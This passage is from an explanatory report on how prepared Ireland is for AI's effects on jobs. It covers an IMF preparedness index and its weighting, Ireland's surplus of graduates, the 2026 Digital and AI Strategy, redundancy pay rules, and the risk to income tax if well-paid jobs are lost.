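| Retraining | Adults aged 25 to 65 who took part in job-related learning |

The researchers put the components on a common scale and average them. Ireland ranks first, followed by Finland and Denmark. *Finance & Development*, the IMF's magazine, later published the ranking under the heading "Prepared to compete" (IMF, *Picture This*, 2026).

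Ireland's lead owes a lot to its universities. The country ranks first of 36 for its supply of graduates with new skills, because so many Irish students take science and technology degrees. For the index, the researchers estimated this supply from the number of graduates in each field between 2013 and 2021. They assumed that these graduates had the same skills as Americans with similar degrees, and didn't test them.

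A country's score also depends on how the components are weighted. According to the note to the published chart, the index is an average of four components, so graduates account for half of the score. The main text describes three equal components, with all graduates counted in one, which would reduce their weight to a third. A country that scores 1.0 on both graduate measures and 0.5 on the other two would have an index of 0.75 with four components and 0.67 with three. Ireland might come first either way, but using four components favours countries with many graduates.

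### What the index leaves out

A 45-year-old payroll clerk gains little from living in a country with many young computer scientists. The index measures adult learning by participation, so a short safety course can look much like a year of retraining. It doesn't cover housing, income support or whether people who retrain find work.

The measure of supply also omits migration, so an Irish graduate who moves to Sydney still counts towards Ireland's supply. Luxembourg, with few graduates of its own, gets many of its skilled workers from abroad, as Ireland's technology sector does.

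The most important omission is demand from employers. Jaumotte and colleagues measure this separately with a Skill Imbalance Index, which compares the supply of new skills with the demand for them. Ireland has the largest surplus of supply among the 36 countries. Its demand ranks ninth, above that of the United States, but its supply is higher still. The researchers recommend that countries in this position help firms absorb skills through incentives for innovation, easier business creation and better access to finance. They recommend expanding training mainly for countries where demand exceeds supply, such as Sweden.

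The third part of the IMF team's advice, on innovation, is more important for Ireland than its brief mention in the staff report suggests. If Irish employers already have more skilled graduates than they can use, extra courses may produce more applicants for the same jobs. Weak hiring of young people in technology since 2023 is consistent with such a surplus.

Other official sources report less of an imbalance. A minister quoted in the Government of Ireland's *Ireland’s AI job market doubles in two years, signalling strong economic momentum* described strong demand for AI skills "matched by solid supply". *Ireland*, a page on the European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, lists shortages of ICT skills among the problems that the country's updated digital plan is meant to address. A surplus of graduates and a shortage of specialists can exist together, since a new graduate can't fill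 a job that requires ten years' experience in cybersecurity.

The European Commission's 2026 country report, summarised on the same website, finds that Ireland's digital strengths have not fully reached the wider economy. The IMF team also worries that AI will widen the already large productivity gap between multinationals and domestic firms, and it advises domestic firms to work more closely with multinationals. The American evidence fits this concern, because the listed companies asking for new skills are larger, younger, more innovative and less short of money than the others. This is only a correlation, so cheap loans would not necessarily turn an ordinary Irish firm into a company like these.

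### The government's strategy

The government published its National Digital and AI Strategy on 18 February 2026, three months before the IMF team finished its visit. According to the Department of the Taoiseach (prime minister)'s *Government Publishes new Digital & AI Strategy* (2026), the strategy contains 90 deliverables, from undersea cables to online safety in schools. The department leads the work, and a cabinet committee oversees it.

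Only a few of the deliverables are about preparing workers:

- A National Skills Observatory will analyse the labour market and identify gaps in training.
- A website called the AI Skilling Platform will bring courses together for employers and individuals.
- A Roadmap for Technology Skills will set out what the country is likely to need.
- A national campaign will promote digital and AI skills.

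If the Observatory gets data good enough to follow workers by age, occupation and employer, it might settle whether AI is reducing the hiring of young people. Its role would be to identify the problem, and the money for retraining would have to come from elsewhere.

The strategy's best-known target is for 75% of enterprises to use AI by 2030, as reported in the Irish Examiner's *Adoption of AI will see Irish job losses*. Over half of large enterprises already use it, but far fewer smaller ones do, according to eolas Magazine's *Artificial intelligence report*. Since nearly all firms are small, the result will depend almost entirely on them. A café that uses a chatbot to write its menu would count the same as an insurer that automates its claims department, so the target is a poor measure of how AI affects workers.

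Encouraging AI can conflict with protecting the people it may displace. Karina Doorley, who co-wrote the ESRI study, told the newspaper that a "speedy digital transition" would minimise the effects on inequality. Jaumotte and colleagues regard speed as a danger, because an economy can absorb a slow change as older workers retire and younger ones train for different jobs. The two views are compatible if Doorley means that displaced workers should find new jobs quickly, but the 75% target speeds up AI adoption instead.

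The State may displace some workers itself. The strategy aims to put all key public services online by 2030, with people using them online 90% of the time. This should mean less work for staff at counters and on phone lines, a group with high exposure to AI and low complementarity with it. In the strategy's *Executive Summary*, the Government of Ireland promises to support AI training for all public servants, but this doesn't guarantee that offices will need as many staff.

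So far, there is better evidence of plans than of results. In June, the IMF team reported that the authorities had introduced a sectoral strategy to encourage firms to adopt AI and considered the Observatory a key tool. It gave no figures for people retrained or firms helped. On 1 December, The Irish Times reported a call at a conference for public and private action on AI and jobs.

### What redundant workers can expect

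The opposition's main complaint is that the government has no plan for people who have already lost their jobs. Sinéad Gibney of the Social Democrats said that Oracle had directly linked its roughly 150 Irish job cuts to AI. The government could point to its skills measures, but the strategy's announcement doesn't list any specifically for people made redundant.

Employers have been less critical. Ibec's *Government publishes new Digital and AI Strategy* (2026) repeated much of the government's description of the strategy and highlighted a campaign to teach small firms about AI. It was a summary for members, so it is weak evidence of what employers think about job displacement.

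Redundancy law does little for new workers. Employees have a right to statutory redundancy pay only after two years of continuous service. They get two weeks' pay for each year worked, plus one extra week, subject to a limit on the weekly pay that counts. Someone on €600 a week would have no right to statutory redundancy pay after 23 months, but would receive €3,000 after two years and €12,600 after ten.

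The two-year rule matters more if AI mainly affects entry-level jobs. Junior staff are the most likely to have less than two years' service and are the cheapest to dismiss, which may influence which jobs employers cut. The rule is usually defended as making it less risky to take on beginners, which a government worried about graduate hiring would not want to discourage. But extending the same formula to people with one year's service would cost an employer only three weeks' pay per worker, which seems unlikely to decide whether a firm hires a graduate.

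Even a generous redundancy scheme would not reach graduates who are not hired in the first place. Apprenticeships, internships and better career guidance, all of which Jaumotte and colleagues recommend, are more relevant to them.

### What fewer well-paid jobs would do to tax

Tax revenue can fall even when everyone stays in work, if their new jobs pay less. In Bangkok on 16 October 2026, Georgieva said AI's net effect on jobs was positive, but that many of the new jobs would be in services, which "don't pay a lot" (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*). She gave the example of young people who would once have gone into routine professional work and now serve coffee.

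If AI pushes well-paid workers into lower-paid jobs, the Irish State will lose much of the income tax they pay. Under the 2025 rules, a single employee paid 20% on the first €44,000 and 40% on the rest, minus €4,000 in tax credits. A programmer earning €100,000 therefore paid €27,200, excluding social insurance and the Universal Social Charge. If she lost that job and found another at €40,000, her pay would fall by 60% and her income tax by 85%, to €4,000.

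Her former employer might pay more tax. Suppose it spends €40,000 a year on AI to do her work and makes €60,000 more profit. At the 15% rate for large multinationals, it would pay an extra €9,000 in tax.

| | Programmer employed | Programmer replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Her income tax | €27,200 | €4,000 |
| Extra corporation tax | – | €9,000 |
| Total | €27,200 | €13,000 |

If the company recorded the extra profit in another country, Ireland would get only the €4,000.

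The State also takes 40% of pay rises, which increases its receipts. If AI raised the pay of nine similar colleagues by €4,000 each, the extra tax would roughly make up the €14,200 difference. The overall effect on receipts therefore depends on how many well-paid people lose their jobs and how much more the others earn, which is why the ESRI study's estimates range from a gain to a large loss.

The Irish Times' *AI report should be a wake up call for government* (2026) argued in April that the threatened jobs are the high-paying ones on which the State's income depends. The IMF team projects that income tax will rise from 6.2% of GDP in 2026, about €40 billion, to 7.0% in 2031, when it expects a budget surplus of 0.5% of GDP. If income tax stayed at 6.2% and nothing else changed, that surplus would become a deficit of 0.3%, or about €2.4 billion. A fairly modest weakness in well-paid employment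 would be enough to cause this, though the calculation isn't a forecast of what AI will do.

### Income from labour and capital

Georgieva warned on 12 October that AI could shift the economy away from labour and towards capital, The Irish Times reported. Most governments tax wages more heavily than profits, so they lose revenue when income moves from wages to profits.

Ireland is unusual in already collecting nearly as much from corporation tax as from income tax. The IMF team projects about €35 billion in corporation tax for 2026. Higher profits at the multinationals could therefore make up for lost income tax, but the State would then depend even more on a handful of companies, which could stop making those profits if the AI boom ends, or move them elsewhere. Income tax is less exposed to departures because it is spread across more than two million people.

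The budget of 6 October moved further in that direction. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the independent budget watchdog, warned that the €8.5 billion package would increase reliance on "high-risk corporation tax", according to The Irish Times' *Watchdog says Budget 2027 puts finances on ‘worse trajectory’* (2026). The council calculated that the government planned to spend about €6 of every €7 it collects from the tax, according to The Irish Times' *Budget puts public finances on worse trajectory, watchdog warns* (2026). That would leave about €5 billion of the €35 billion in receipts to save, although the IMF team thinks roughly half of the tax is a windfall.

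The Department of Finance warned of "risks to employment prospects from AI over the medium-term", according to The Irish Times' *Will AI kill our rosy jobs growth forecasts?* (2026). The warning does not itself change the forecasts or commit the government to setting money aside. In November the European Commission predicted that Ireland's budget surplus would halve by 2028 because spending is growing faster than revenue, as The Irish Times' *State’s budget surplus will halve by 2028 as spending outpaces revenue* (2026) reported.

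The IMF team recommends saving more of the corporation tax windfall in the State's two savings funds and raising more from other taxes. It cites estimates by the fiscal council, which can be converted into euros using the team's 2026 national income figure.

| Reform | Share of modified national income | Approximate yield |
|---|---|---|
| Higher local property tax | 1.1% | €3.9 billion |
| Ending reduced VAT rates | 0.9% | €3.2 billion |
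| Reforming social insurance and the universal social charge | 0.7% | €2.5 billion |

The team proposed these reforms to reduce reliance on corporation tax, but some would protect revenue against AI better than others. Social insurance and the universal social charge depend heavily on pay, so they would weaken along with income tax if good jobs disappeared. VAT would fall if people spent less. Property tax is the safest of these options because a house can still be taxed after its owner loses a job, though the owner may struggle to pay.

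Broadening the tax base is also the hardest measure to persuade voters to accept. Officials told the IMF team that it "could happen over time", and said it was encouraging that most homeowners had paid the latest property tax increase.
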